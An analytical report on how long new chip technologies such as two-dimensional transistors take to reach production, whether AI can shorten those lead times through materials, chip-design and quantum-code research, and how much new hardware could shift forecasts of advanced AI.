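The choice of starting point changes these figures a lot. Researchers at Berkeley demonstrated a fin-shaped transistor closer to the modern design in 1998, and counting from then would cut the lead time to 14 years. EUV took 23 years if counted from the first working transistor made with it, in 1996, and gate-all-around transistors took 19 if counted from Samsung's stacked version of 2003. The ITRS puts the first research papers up to about 12 years before a product, and the first papers on circuits up to about five years before. None of these later starting points reduces any lead time in the table to less than eight years.

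### What six cases can show

The six cases show that even technologies with strong industry support have needed eight years or more to reach production. They are too few, and were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate the probability that a new material will succeed.

The sample also has survivorship bias, because five of the six technologies reached the market. IBM gave up its project to build a superconducting computer in 1983, after more than a decade. Seymour Cray built a supercomputer from gallium arsenide chips, but his company delivered only one before going bankrupt in 1995. In 2011 the ITRS set 2019 as the date for transistors with channels of germanium or compounds such as indium gallium arsenide, and considered moving it up to 2015. Chipmakers have since added germanium to some silicon transistors, but none mass-produces processors with the compound channels. An average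 over successful technologies leaves out such cases, so it understates the typical wait.

Past timelines can also overstate how long a new technology would take now. Some of the long waits reflect a lack of demand, and AI companies now spend enough that a useful device might not have to wait for customers. But money was not the only constraint on EUV, and it won't remove the need to test a new material over years of simulated use.

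Chips that need no new factory process arrive much sooner. Google designed, built and installed its first tensor processing unit in 15 months. Cerebras announced its wafer-scale chip in 2019, about three years after its founding, using a TSMC process already in use for other chips. AMD could stack memory on its processors in 2022 partly because makers of camera sensors had used a similar bonding method for years. Digital spiking chips, reversible chips made of ordinary transistors and analog chips based on existing flash memory could also be made with existing processes. If one of them proved useful for large models, a lead time of two to five years would be more realistic than the figures in the table.

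### How often technology jumps

Lead times would matter less if a breakthrough could suddenly put a technology decades ahead. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for such jumps in 38 trends, including the length of bridges and the strength of chess programs. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a measure had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If an invention now takes it to 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

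Ten events produced clear jumps of more than a century's progress, and 12 of the 38 trends contained at least one. The average trend had about 0.001 of these jumps per year, or a 1% chance of one in any decade. The researchers chose trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so they call their results a loose upper bound. A follow-up, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, estimates that about four of 50 technologies would show such a jump, and suggests even this may be too high. But many of the trends cover centuries in which technology changed slowly, so the yearly rate could be higher today.

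This way of counting suits slow trends better than fast ones. AI chip performance per dollar grows 1.49× a year, so a ten-year jump, the smallest the study counts, would be a 54-fold gain. A hundred-year jump would be a gain of about 10^17. A tenfold gain, equal to 5.8 years of that trend, would be extremely important to the chip industry, but the study wouldn't count it. The base rate is therefore evidence against sudden gains of 50-fold or more, but provides little evidence about smaller ones.

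A record for a material or a single device can jump without any jump in what buyers get for their money. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the highest known superconducting temperature by as much as 140 years of progress at the previous rate, yet AI data centers still don't use superconducting processors. Nuclear weapons released far more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they released more per dollar. Communication cables may be the closest comparison with chips. AI Impacts measured the amount of data a cable could carry multiplied by the distance it could carry it, and found no jump of even ten years' progress between 1840 and 2015, although optical fiber replaced copper in that time.

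### Where the roadmaps put silicon's successors

The next generations of chips will still use silicon. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that TSMC plans to start mass production of its A14 generation in late 2028 and that Intel's 14A is on a similar schedule. Both use nanosheets, which are gate-all-around transistors with a stack of thin silicon channels.

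Imec, which develops new processes with TSMC, Intel, Samsung and others, has published the most detailed plan for later chip generations. The "A" in the generation names stands for angstrom, a tenth of a nanometer, but the names no longer match the size of anything on the chip.

| Generation | Expected date | Main transistors | Where other semiconductors might come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A14 | 2028 | Silicon nanosheets | Oxide transistors in the layer that connects processor and memory |
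| A7 | 2033–34 | N-type and p-type silicon transistors stacked on each other | Two-dimensional transistors in power switches and voltage regulators |
| A3 | 2038–40 | Improved stacked silicon | Two-dimensional transistors in memory layers |
| A2 | 2041–43 | Stacked transistors with two-dimensional channels | Main logic circuits |

The dates are ranges because accounts of imec's 2026 plans differ. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) puts A2 around 2041. Mujtaba, in *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034*, describes a version with A2 in 2043 and notes that its years mark the end of development, not the start of production.

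Imec plans to use two-dimensional materials first where they don't have to be very small or fast, so that factories can learn to handle them. The fastest circuits would come last. Stacked silicon is much closer to production. In June 2026 Samsung presented stacked transistors with gates 42 nanometers apart, according to *2026 IEEE Symposium on VLSI Technology Images and Captions* (2026). Imec plans the same spacing for A7.

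Such plans have often been wrong by several years. The ITRS gave 2015 as the date for fin-shaped transistors, but Intel announced production in 2011. More often the dates slip. Allan (2010) showed the industry planning to produce chips on 450-millimeter wafers in 2014–16, but the largest factories still use 300-millimeter ones. In February 2023, imec's *Smaller, better, faster* put A2 in 2036, 13 years away. By 2026 it was at least 15 years away. The ITRS also set dates for targets that nobody knew how to reach, and warned against treating every number as "on the road to sure implementation".

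### Carrying a 2026 result forward

In June 2026, imec, TSMC and ASML used factory equipment to put n-type and p-type two-dimensional transistors on one 300-millimeter wafer, which makes the experiment a good test case. imec (2026) reports channels as short as 28 nanometers, printed with a single EUV exposure. The engineers made the tungsten contacts first and laid the two-dimensional film on top to avoid damaging it.

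The experiment made progress on combining the two types of transistor, one of the three obstacles that imec had called most critical in 2025. The other two were making low-resistance contacts by methods a factory can use and controlling doping, the addition of impurities that set how a semiconductor conducts. Factories dope silicon by firing ions into the crystal, but this method badly damages a sheet three atoms thick.

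The lead times in the table give very different production dates depending on the year they are counted from. The 2026 experiment could count as the first demonstration of a process that a factory might use. But by the table's definition, the count starts no later than 2011, when researchers in Switzerland reported a transistor with a single layer of molybdenum disulfide.

| If two-dimensional transistors take as long as | Counting from 2026 | Counting from 2011 |
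|---|---|---|
| High-k metal gates (8 years) | 2034 | 2019, already missed |
| Fin-shaped transistors (23 years) | 2049 | 2034 |
| Gate-all-around transistors (34 years) | 2060 | 2045 |

The earliest date still possible is 2034 on either count. The ITRS allows six to eight years between the start of industrial development and production, which would give 2032–34 if companies committed to the technology now. Imec's dates for main logic circuits, 2041–43, fall near the slow end of the second column. Unless AI speeds up the work, reaching production in the mid-2030s would require solving the remaining problems as quickly as the high-k ones were solved.

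Making the transistors reliable enough could alone take most of that time. In the June experiment, a transistor counted as working if it carried at least 100,000 times as much current when on as when off, and 6% failed. A chip the size of Nvidia's B300 would need a failure rate of one in 300 billion, which is about 20 billion times lower. Even if engineers cut the rate tenfold every year, reaching that level would take ten years. Spare circuits would relax the requirement, but a processor also needs its working transistors to behave almost identically, which is a stricter test than turning on and off.

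Silicon would keep improving in the meantime. If its performance per dollar continues to grow 1.49× a year, a chip with two-dimensional transistors that arrived in 2034 would compete with silicon chips that did about 24 times as much per dollar as those of 2026. If factories follow imec's plan, the first two-dimensional transistors in a commercial AI chip will switch its power supply on and off while silicon does the computing.

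## Whether AI can shorten these lead times itself

People did nearly all the research behind the six technologies in the lead-time table. AI now does some research too, so new chips might take less time. 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once in October 2026, some with computer-checked proofs. In the same article, Liam Fedus, one of the creators of ChatGPT, argues that AI should move into the laboratory next. If AI could speed up transistor research as it is speeding up mathematics, a wait of decades might shrink to a few years. But unlike a theorem, which takes only thought and a proof checker, a new transistor also requires furnaces, wafers and months of tests.

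### What faster thinking is worth

Suppose a technology needs 15 years to get from the first demonstration to production. Five of those years go on thinking, which includes reading, calculating, designing and deciding what to try next. The other ten go on physical work, such as growing materials, testing devices and building factories. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the lead time becomes

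5/10 + 10 = 10.5 years.

This is Amdahl's law again. Even instant thinking would leave ten years of physical work.

| | Physical work at today's speed | Twice as fast | Five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking at today's speed | 15 years | 10 years | 7 years |
| Thinking ten times as fast | 10.5 years | 5.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Instant thinking | 10 years | 5 years | 2 years |

Doubling the speed of the physical work saves slightly more time than making the thinking ten times faster. The five-to-ten split is an illustration, since nobody has measured the actual split for the technologies in the lead-time table.

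The calculation also leaves out the way better thinking can reduce the amount of physical work. A batch of wafers takes roughly three months to pass through an advanced factory. If each batch depends on the results of the last, engineers get about four attempts a year, or 40 in ten years. An AI that chose its experiments well enough to need only 20 attempts would save five years, even if the factory ran no faster.

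### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues argue in detail that AI could speed up the development of its own hardware. They describe three feedback loops in which better AI improves something that produces better AI.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delays | Chance that the loop alone keeps accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About three months to train a new model | About 50% |
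| Chip technology | Research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Months to bring new technology into factories, then many more to make enough chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, with robots | Years to build a factory | About 80% |

Davidson and colleagues define progress as accelerating if each equal step in AI capability takes less time than the one before. Whether this happens depends on how much improvement a doubling of research effort brings. If it makes software 2.3 times as efficient, the same chips can run more than twice as many AI researchers, so the next doubling comes sooner. At 1.7 times, progress gradually slows. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for the first two loops together and 90% for all three, but they call these numbers very rough and leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

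The chip loop scores higher than the software loop because chip research has been so productive. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that investment in semiconductors grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip grew a millionfold. Computing power therefore doubled about 20 times while investment doubled a little over four times, or nearly five doublings for each doubling of investment. But the investment paid for cleanrooms and machines as well as researchers. Davidson and colleagues accept that extra thinking alone would achieve less, though they still expect computing power to more than double for each doubling of effort.

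The 65% is the chance that the chip loop accelerates, and it doesn't indicate how soon. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing as many chips as the world already has would take about a year. Basic materials science, they add, sometimes has very long lags. They don't expect this to hold back the whole loop, because chip design and better factory equipment contribute more to progress than new materials do. If they are right, AI could improve chips for years without atom-thin transistors or nanotubes, so those materials are less likely to be what makes advanced AI arrive sooner.

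### Predicted crystals and real ones

In materials science, predictions can get far ahead of fabrication. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, including about 380,000 that it rated the most stable. A crystal is stable in this sense if, by calculation, it would not release energy by breaking down into other compounds. The calculation doesn't provide a recipe for making the crystal or show that it has a use. In 2024 the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

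The A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory in Berkeley, was an attempt to close this gap. Its robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and took X-ray measurements, while software identified the products and chose what to try next. In 2023 its creators reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues reanalyzed the X-ray data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. Each element had its own positions in the predicted crystals, but similar atoms in real crystals can share positions at random. The critics judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyze the samples better.

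The robots worked quickly, but the interpretation of their results was disputed. Interpretation is part of the thinking, and automating it can produce wrong conclusions quickly.

Other automated laboratories have had clearer successes. In 2024 a network of laboratories in Canada, the United States, Scotland and Japan reported 21 new organic materials for lasers that were among the best of their kind. Software shared results between the sites and chose which molecules to try next. The researchers measured how well the products emitted light, so they could show that the materials were useful as well as new.

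The most relevant result for chips is an AI system that Haozhe Wang's group at Duke University described in August 2026. It chose the growth conditions for a two-dimensional semiconductor based on published papers and the limits of the laboratory's equipment. 孙 (2026), in *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI*, reports that the material grew on the first attempt, whereas Wang's students had expected several more months of trials. The AI saved physical work by making most of those trials unnecessary. People took part throughout, and Wang doesn't describe the process as fully automatic. 孙 also points out that making a material reliably a hundred times is often harder than making it once. A chip factory has to do so across thousands of wafers.

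Newer AI models can search for chip materials with little help, but they still struggle to find ones that a laboratory could make. *Material Discovery Bench*, from the company Discovered Materials, tests whether models can find insulators that conduct heat well, which stacked chips need. All seven models found new materials that were stable according to quantum-mechanical calculations. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged four per run, but only one material from the whole test had a plausible synthesis route. The company is now trying to make the materials in its laboratory. Later models may well suggest better recipes, but researchers will still have to test them.

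### Better layouts for silicon

AI has already helped design chips that companies sell. In 2022 Nvidia reported that a reinforcement learning program had designed circuits for addition that were up to 25% smaller than those from a leading design tool and just as fast. Nvidia's H100 chip contains nearly 13,000 circuits designed this way. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2025 that his company's models had found ways to shrink parts of its own chip. He added that human engineers would probably have found the same improvements, but only after another month or so of work.

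Google's layout method is more controversial. Before a factory can make a chip, engineers have to decide where to put large components such as memory blocks, and these positions determine how long the wires will be. In 2021 Google described a program, later named AlphaChip, that learned to place these components one at a time. In less than six hours, it produced layouts that Google said were at least as good as those that engineers spent months on.

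Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and reported in 2023 that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a much older technique, generally did better. Google's researchers replied that the group had not trained the program on earlier chips first, which was central to the method, and had given it far less computing power. Another critic, Igor Markov, argued in 2024 that the original comparisons were unfair and that outsiders could not fully reproduce them.

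The dispute is about whether AlphaChip is better than other software, since the older methods are automatic too. Google has used AlphaChip in several generations of its tensor processing units. For one of them, it reported wires 6.2% shorter than in its experts' layouts. Even if wires used all of a chip's energy, this gain would equal only about three months of ordinary progress in efficiency.

Faster design could save much more time than that. A company that needs two years to design a chip could release its products a year earlier if AI halved the time. The factory would still need about three months to make the first wafers, and engineers would then have to test them and perhaps correct the design. Silicon chips get the full benefit because their manufacturing process already exists. Chips made from two-dimensional transistors can't be produced until their process is developed, however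 quickly AI can design them, and in the meantime the same AI tools improve the silicon chips they would compete with.

### Decoders and codes for quantum computers

AI can help quantum computing more directly, because much of error correction is mathematics that a computer can check. For example, a neural network can serve as the decoder that identifies errors. It can learn a particular machine's error patterns from that machine's data, including patterns that a standard decoder ignores.

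Speed used to be the main objection to neural decoders, which have only about a microsecond per round on a superconducting machine. *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (2025) reports that Google's AlphaQubit 2 decoder is fast enough for surface codes up to distance 11 on commercially available hardware. But a decoder can keep up with the stream of data and still return each answer too late. *Maximum Likelihood Decoding of Quantum Error Correction Codes* (2026) notes that sending data to a graphics chip and collecting it into batches causes delays that are too long for immediate corrections.

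A decoder built into the control electronics has now overcome this delay in a small experiment. In *Real-time Surface-Code Error Correction Using an FPGA-based Neural-Network Decoder* (2026), a neural network corrected errors on a running superconducting processor, using a code with a distance of only 3. Measuring, decoding and responding took 550 nanoseconds in total, of which decoding took 124.

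AI's largest contribution so far may be to error-correcting codes. In March 2026 researchers at Caltech and the startup Oratomic published a design for a quantum computer whose qubits are atoms held in place by laser light. Its new codes came from an "LLM-assisted heuristic computer search", according to an appendix to the paper, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The largest code packs 1,480 logical qubits into 5,278 physical ones, not counting the extra qubits needed for checks. The paper calculates that 11,961 physical qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in about 264 days, and that about 26,000 might do it in ten.

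*AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the team's key algorithms at first performed about 1,000 times worse than the final versions. Robert Huang, one of the researchers, gave the problem to OpenEvolve, a program in which language models such as Gemini and Claude propose changes, a test scores them and the best are kept for the next round. It tried thousands of ideas. Huang said that without it, the team would probably have tried a few and given up. The researchers then spent months checking the result. John Preskill, another member of the team, said that people were still the main drivers of the research.

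Other groups have since used AI in similar ways. IBM Research's *Can LLMs discover quantum error correction codes?* describes a search that produced 465 new candidate codes. One of them holds 50 logical qubits, while the previous record for its family was 16, but it corrects relatively few errors. IBM cautions that much more work is needed to show that any of the codes are useful. In *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (Lahiri and Marquardt, 2026), a language model wrote circuits and a separate program tested every relevant combination of faults. In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (Crichigno and Flammia, 2026), AI agents optimize circuits, and an exact checker that they can't change certifies every result.

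Much of this success comes from how quickly a computer can score a candidate code, which lets an AI make thousands of bad guesses on the way to a good one. Fast scoring also helps conventional software. *High-rate qLDPC processors* (Bhardwaj, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes another promising family of codes, which the researchers found by using theorems to rule out most candidates and then searching the rest by brute force. Their program checks millions of codes an hour on one graphics chip.

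Designing better codes also reduces the amount of hardware needed. Cain and colleagues' design needs about a tenth as many qubits as earlier designs with smaller codes, but it is still far beyond today's machines. Researchers have trapped 6,100 atoms without computing with them, and have run error-corrected operations on up to about 500 atoms. The design also assumes that a round of checks takes one millisecond, while a recent machine needed several milliseconds. Jeff Thompson, who runs a rival company, told Ostrovsky that many of the assumptions were untested and that it is very easy to shrink a design by assuming better qubits.

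Caltech (2026) suggests that useful quantum computers could in theory be operating by the end of the decade. If so, AI will have shortened a hardware lead time considerably. But this would do little to make advanced AI arrive sooner, because a smaller quantum computer can't train a language model any faster than a large one could.

### Simulation and robots

One objection to the 10.5-year calculation is that AI can speed up the physical work too. Simulations can replace some experiments, and robots can do others around the clock.

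A team of AI agents can run complex materials simulations from start to finish, which used to require a specialist, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026). *AI helps design new materials that work in the real world* (Winn, 2026) describes an addition that makes AI design programs propose more stable and practical materials, so researchers spend less time rejecting bad ones.

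Such tools work best on questions about materials without flaws. Many delays in chip manufacturing come from unexpected flaws, such as tiny holes in a transferred film or sodium left over from its growth. A simulation can include these flaws only after someone has found and measured them. It can then save a lot of work, for example by predicting how much contamination a transistor can tolerate.

A robotic laboratory that runs 168 hours a week instead of 40 can do about four times as many experiments with the same equipment. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes laboratories that already work through the night on batteries and cancer treatments, although, as the title suggests, people still have to deal with breakdowns. Running continuously helps less when each experiment depends on the last. A robot with a hundred furnaces can grow a hundred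 films at once, but if each film takes ten hours to grow, the results still take ten hours.

The last stages are the hardest to shorten. Chipmakers commonly test for wear by running chips hot for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, to imitate years of use. With a new material, they first have to learn how heat speeds up its particular kinds of failure, which requires longer tests. Factories also take years to build. TSMC began work on its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, using a process it had already run in Taiwan.

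Robots might eventually speed up factory construction if there were enough of them. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that the world's car factories could be converted to produce between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year. But companies would first have to develop robots that can do the work and convert the factories. In 80,000 Hours' slower scenarios, in which chips and robots lead the acceleration, it takes 5 to 20 years.

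Physical work could therefore become five times faster, which together with tenfold faster thinking would cut the 15-year lead time to 2.5 years. But nothing in chip manufacturing has come close to a fivefold speedup yet. A twofold speedup seems more plausible in the near term, especially for technologies still in the laboratory, where the Duke result suggests that AI can prevent many failed attempts.

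### Which comes first

Even a large reduction in lead times might come too late to make advanced AI arrive sooner. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to speed up software research first, then chip technology and finally chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can train on all the data from their own work. Individual specialists hold much of the knowledge in chip research, and they pass it on to apprentices and don't work for AI companies. Chip research tasks are also more varied, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment.

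Suppose that in 2030 AI becomes able to do research ten times as fast as people and starts work on a technology with the 15-year lead time. The table above puts production in mid-2040 if physical work continues at today's speed, in mid-2035 if that speed doubles, and in mid-2032 if it increases fivefold. The same AI would also be working on its own software. At about three months per training run, developers could train ten successive models before the hardware arrived, even in the fastest case. An AI that can do ten years of research in one is already close to what many forecasters mean by advanced AI, so the new hardware would be a result of advanced AI rather than a cause of it.

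The ordering argument is weaker if AI that is far from general can shorten lead times now. Oratomic's researchers and several of the groups that followed used ordinary language models. A technology already close to production could also benefit sooner. If only three years of factory work remain, doubling the speed saves a year and a half. An analog chip based on existing flash memory is much closer to that point than a processor made from two-dimensional materials.

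Software progress might also stall. Davidson and colleagues give the software loop only about an even chance of accelerating by itself. In one of their scenarios, AI quickly makes its own software about a thousand times as efficient and then runs out of easy improvements, so further progress must wait for better chips and more factories. If forecasters define advanced AI as a level reached before that stall, new hardware would still arrive too late to matter, but if they define it as a higher level, the date would depend on how fast people and robots could build the hardware.

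## How much these possibilities should move an AI forecast

New hardware can speed up the arrival of advanced AI only if the hardware is ready first, so its value depends heavily on which forecast of that arrival is right. Forecasts made in 2026 range from 2027 to 2050.

### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, who compiled the 2020 list of possible accelerants. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave dates for a superhuman AI researcher and for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks. The first milestone is reached when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

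The group's August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), is mainly about an easier milestone, the automated coder. An AI counts as an automated coder when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports much later dates from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) compares the panel's forecast with that of the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. Benaich predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, and Lee asks how anyone could score that prediction.

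| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
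| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AI that beats top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050 |

The two groups disagree about the pace of progress, and different definitions don't explain the gap. AI that beats top experts at virtually everything is at least as hard to build as the AI the panel had in mind, yet Lifland and colleagues expect it much sooner.

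The panel's forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public were furthest below the actual results, while AI experts were closer but still too low. Todd, who is on the panel, had forecast that AI would solve 32% of the FrontierMath benchmark's problems by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% in September 2026. This is a good reason to treat 2050 as too late, although errors on benchmarks over 18 months don't show how far off a 24-year forecast is. The AI Futures Project has slightly overestimated the pace. It estimated in August that events were moving at 70–90% of the speed of its *AI 2027* scenario.

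The chance that a technology due in 2034 arrives in time is the chance that advanced AI takes until at least 2034. That chance is a little over 20% for the automated coder on Halstead's August numbers, and well above half for AGI on the panel's median. If Lifland and colleagues are right, almost nothing described so far can arrive in time, since even an analog chip built on existing flash memory would probably need until 2028 or later.

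### Twice the pace at Anthropic

Lifland and colleagues moved their dates mainly because of one report. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes Claude. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

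METR's public evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

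Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump with Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, would also explain the public models but not the unreleased ones. Progress had also sped up across the industry before the period METR studied. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of training. The acceleration is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

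The faster AI is already progressing, the less time a hardware gain saves. The AI Futures Project assumes that scores on the index rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, so if scores rise twice as fast, that logarithm is also growing twice as fast. If software improves independently of hardware, a tenfold hardware gain that saved seven months at the old pace would now save three and a half.

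Hardware also accounts for a smaller share of AI progress than it used to. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if training compute is growing no faster than before, the speedup must come from software, which must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as it was. If training compute grows 5× a year and software used to improve 10× a year, compute's share of the growth has fallen from about 40% to about 20%.

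But by Cotra's argument, chips could also become more valuable, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In her simple model, the speed of software research grows with the square root of researchers' labor and the square root of computing power for experiments. AI would then have to speed up researchers' work four- to ninefold to make software improve two to three times as fast. Because easy ideas run out sooner at the higher pace, she guesses that the speedup in researchers' work is now about tenfold. By the same rule, ten times as much computing power for experiments would make software research about 3.2 times as fast, at least until ideas became harder to find. The simple conversion from hardware gains to years leaves this out, so it may understate the value of a large gain.

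Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to match METR's result, gave a median of February 2027. These methods agree partly because most of them depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures for how much its staff gain from AI. Their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November, so something in it was wrong, and they have not yet worked out what.

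### How timeline models handle hardware

Cotra wrote the best-known forecasting model of the previous generation, a 2020 report on "biological anchors". She first estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative model by comparing it with biological quantities, such as the computing a human brain does in a lifetime or all the computing done by evolution. She then projected how much computing a developer could afford each year by multiplying expected spending by the computing a dollar buys and by the efficiency of software. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it up to about 2040.

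In that model, the price of computing halved roughly every 2.5 years until it approached a limit. The model had no separate term for a new computing paradigm, so a reader who expected one had to change the price curve in the accompanying spreadsheet. Cheaper hardware mattered a great deal because everything else in the model changed slowly. If software efficiency also doubled every 2.5 years and spending had stopped growing, a tenfold fall in price would have equaled just over four years of progress.

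Epoch AI's GATE, released in 2025, is a model of the whole economy. Investors in the model pay for chips and for research that makes chips and software more efficient, with diminishing returns and an upper limit. Better hardware therefore arrives gradually as spending rises, and a user can represent a new computing paradigm only by changing these assumptions. Cheaper computing compounds in GATE because it automates more work, which raises output and pays for more chips. 80,000 Hours uses GATE as its example of a slower takeoff, in which hardware and robots matter more than software.

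The AI Futures Project's current model takes projected growth in computing power as an input and combines it with the work of human and AI researchers to calculate software progress. More computing power would make the model's forecast dates earlier, but it accounts for a new kind of hardware only if someone edits the projection. According to the August update, the model leaves out automated hardware research and any unprecedented speedup in chip production. As of that update, the project had also not updated the input data since December 2025.

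The group also uses a simpler model with no hardware term. It starts with coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2 today, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. A better chip could change that forecast only by changing the doubling time.

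Leaving out new paradigms is reasonable for a forecast of 2027 or 2028, because no new material can reach data centers in quantity by then. The omission matters more for the later part of the distribution. According to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, growth in computing power and in the number of researchers slows in later years, which stretches the late tail of the forecast. New hardware could keep computing power growing in those years.

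### What AI researchers say about cheaper hardware

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers how much hardware matters. It told them that the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 20 over ten years, and asked how much less AI progress they would have expected if it had fallen by only a factor of 5, about half as far on a logarithmic scale. It asked similar questions about having half as much of other inputs, such as researchers' effort and training data. The survey in late 2023 had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI venues, and each question went to a random part of the sample.

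Individual answers varied widely, but on average respondents put falling computing costs among the most important inputs and researchers' effort among the least important. In other words, they thought slower hardware progress would have held AI back considerably.

A worked example suggests a smaller effect. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares OpenAI's GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a small model that reached the same level seven years later for $73, about a 600-fold fall in cost. The essay roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to optimization for particular machines, and 8 to better data. On a logarithmic scale, hardware supplied 28% of the improvement. If hardware had improved half as much, reaching the same cost would have taken about one more year.

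The two results don't directly conflict. The nanochat comparison measures the cost of matching an old model, while the largest models also improved because cheaper chips led companies to buy more of them. The respondents were also describing the past, and they answered before AI did much AI research.

AI researchers aren't expert forecasters. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. By his account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Researchers' answers to the hardware question may be more reliable than their dates, because they concern causes the researchers have seen at work, but they are still opinions.

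### An expected shift of 16 days

A forecaster can combine the four premises into one number. The values below are made up to illustrate the calculation, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a technology helps with a real limit on AI. If it does, there is a 0.3 chance that its advantage survives comparison with conventional chips. If that also holds, there is a 0.5 chance that industry can make it in quantity, and then a 0.5 chance that it arrives in time. Success would bring advanced AI forward by two years. The expected shift is

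0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 years = 0.045 years,

or about 16 days.

Gaining two years on the training-compute trend takes a 25-fold improvement, so the example makes a generous assumption about the technology's power. The result is small because the chance that all four premises hold is only 2.25%.

| Change to the example | Chance that all four hold | Gain | Expected shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25% | 2 years | 16 days |
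| Chance of helping with a real limit, and of beating conventional chips, raised to 0.6 each | 9% | 2 years | 66 days |
| AI progress twice as fast | 2.25% | 1 year | 8 days |
| Chance of arriving in time cut to 0.1 | 0.45% | 2 years | 3 days |
| Chance of arriving in time raised to 0.9 | 4.05% | 2 years | 30 days |
| Same, and only chip performance per dollar still growing | 4.05% | 8.1 years | 4 months |

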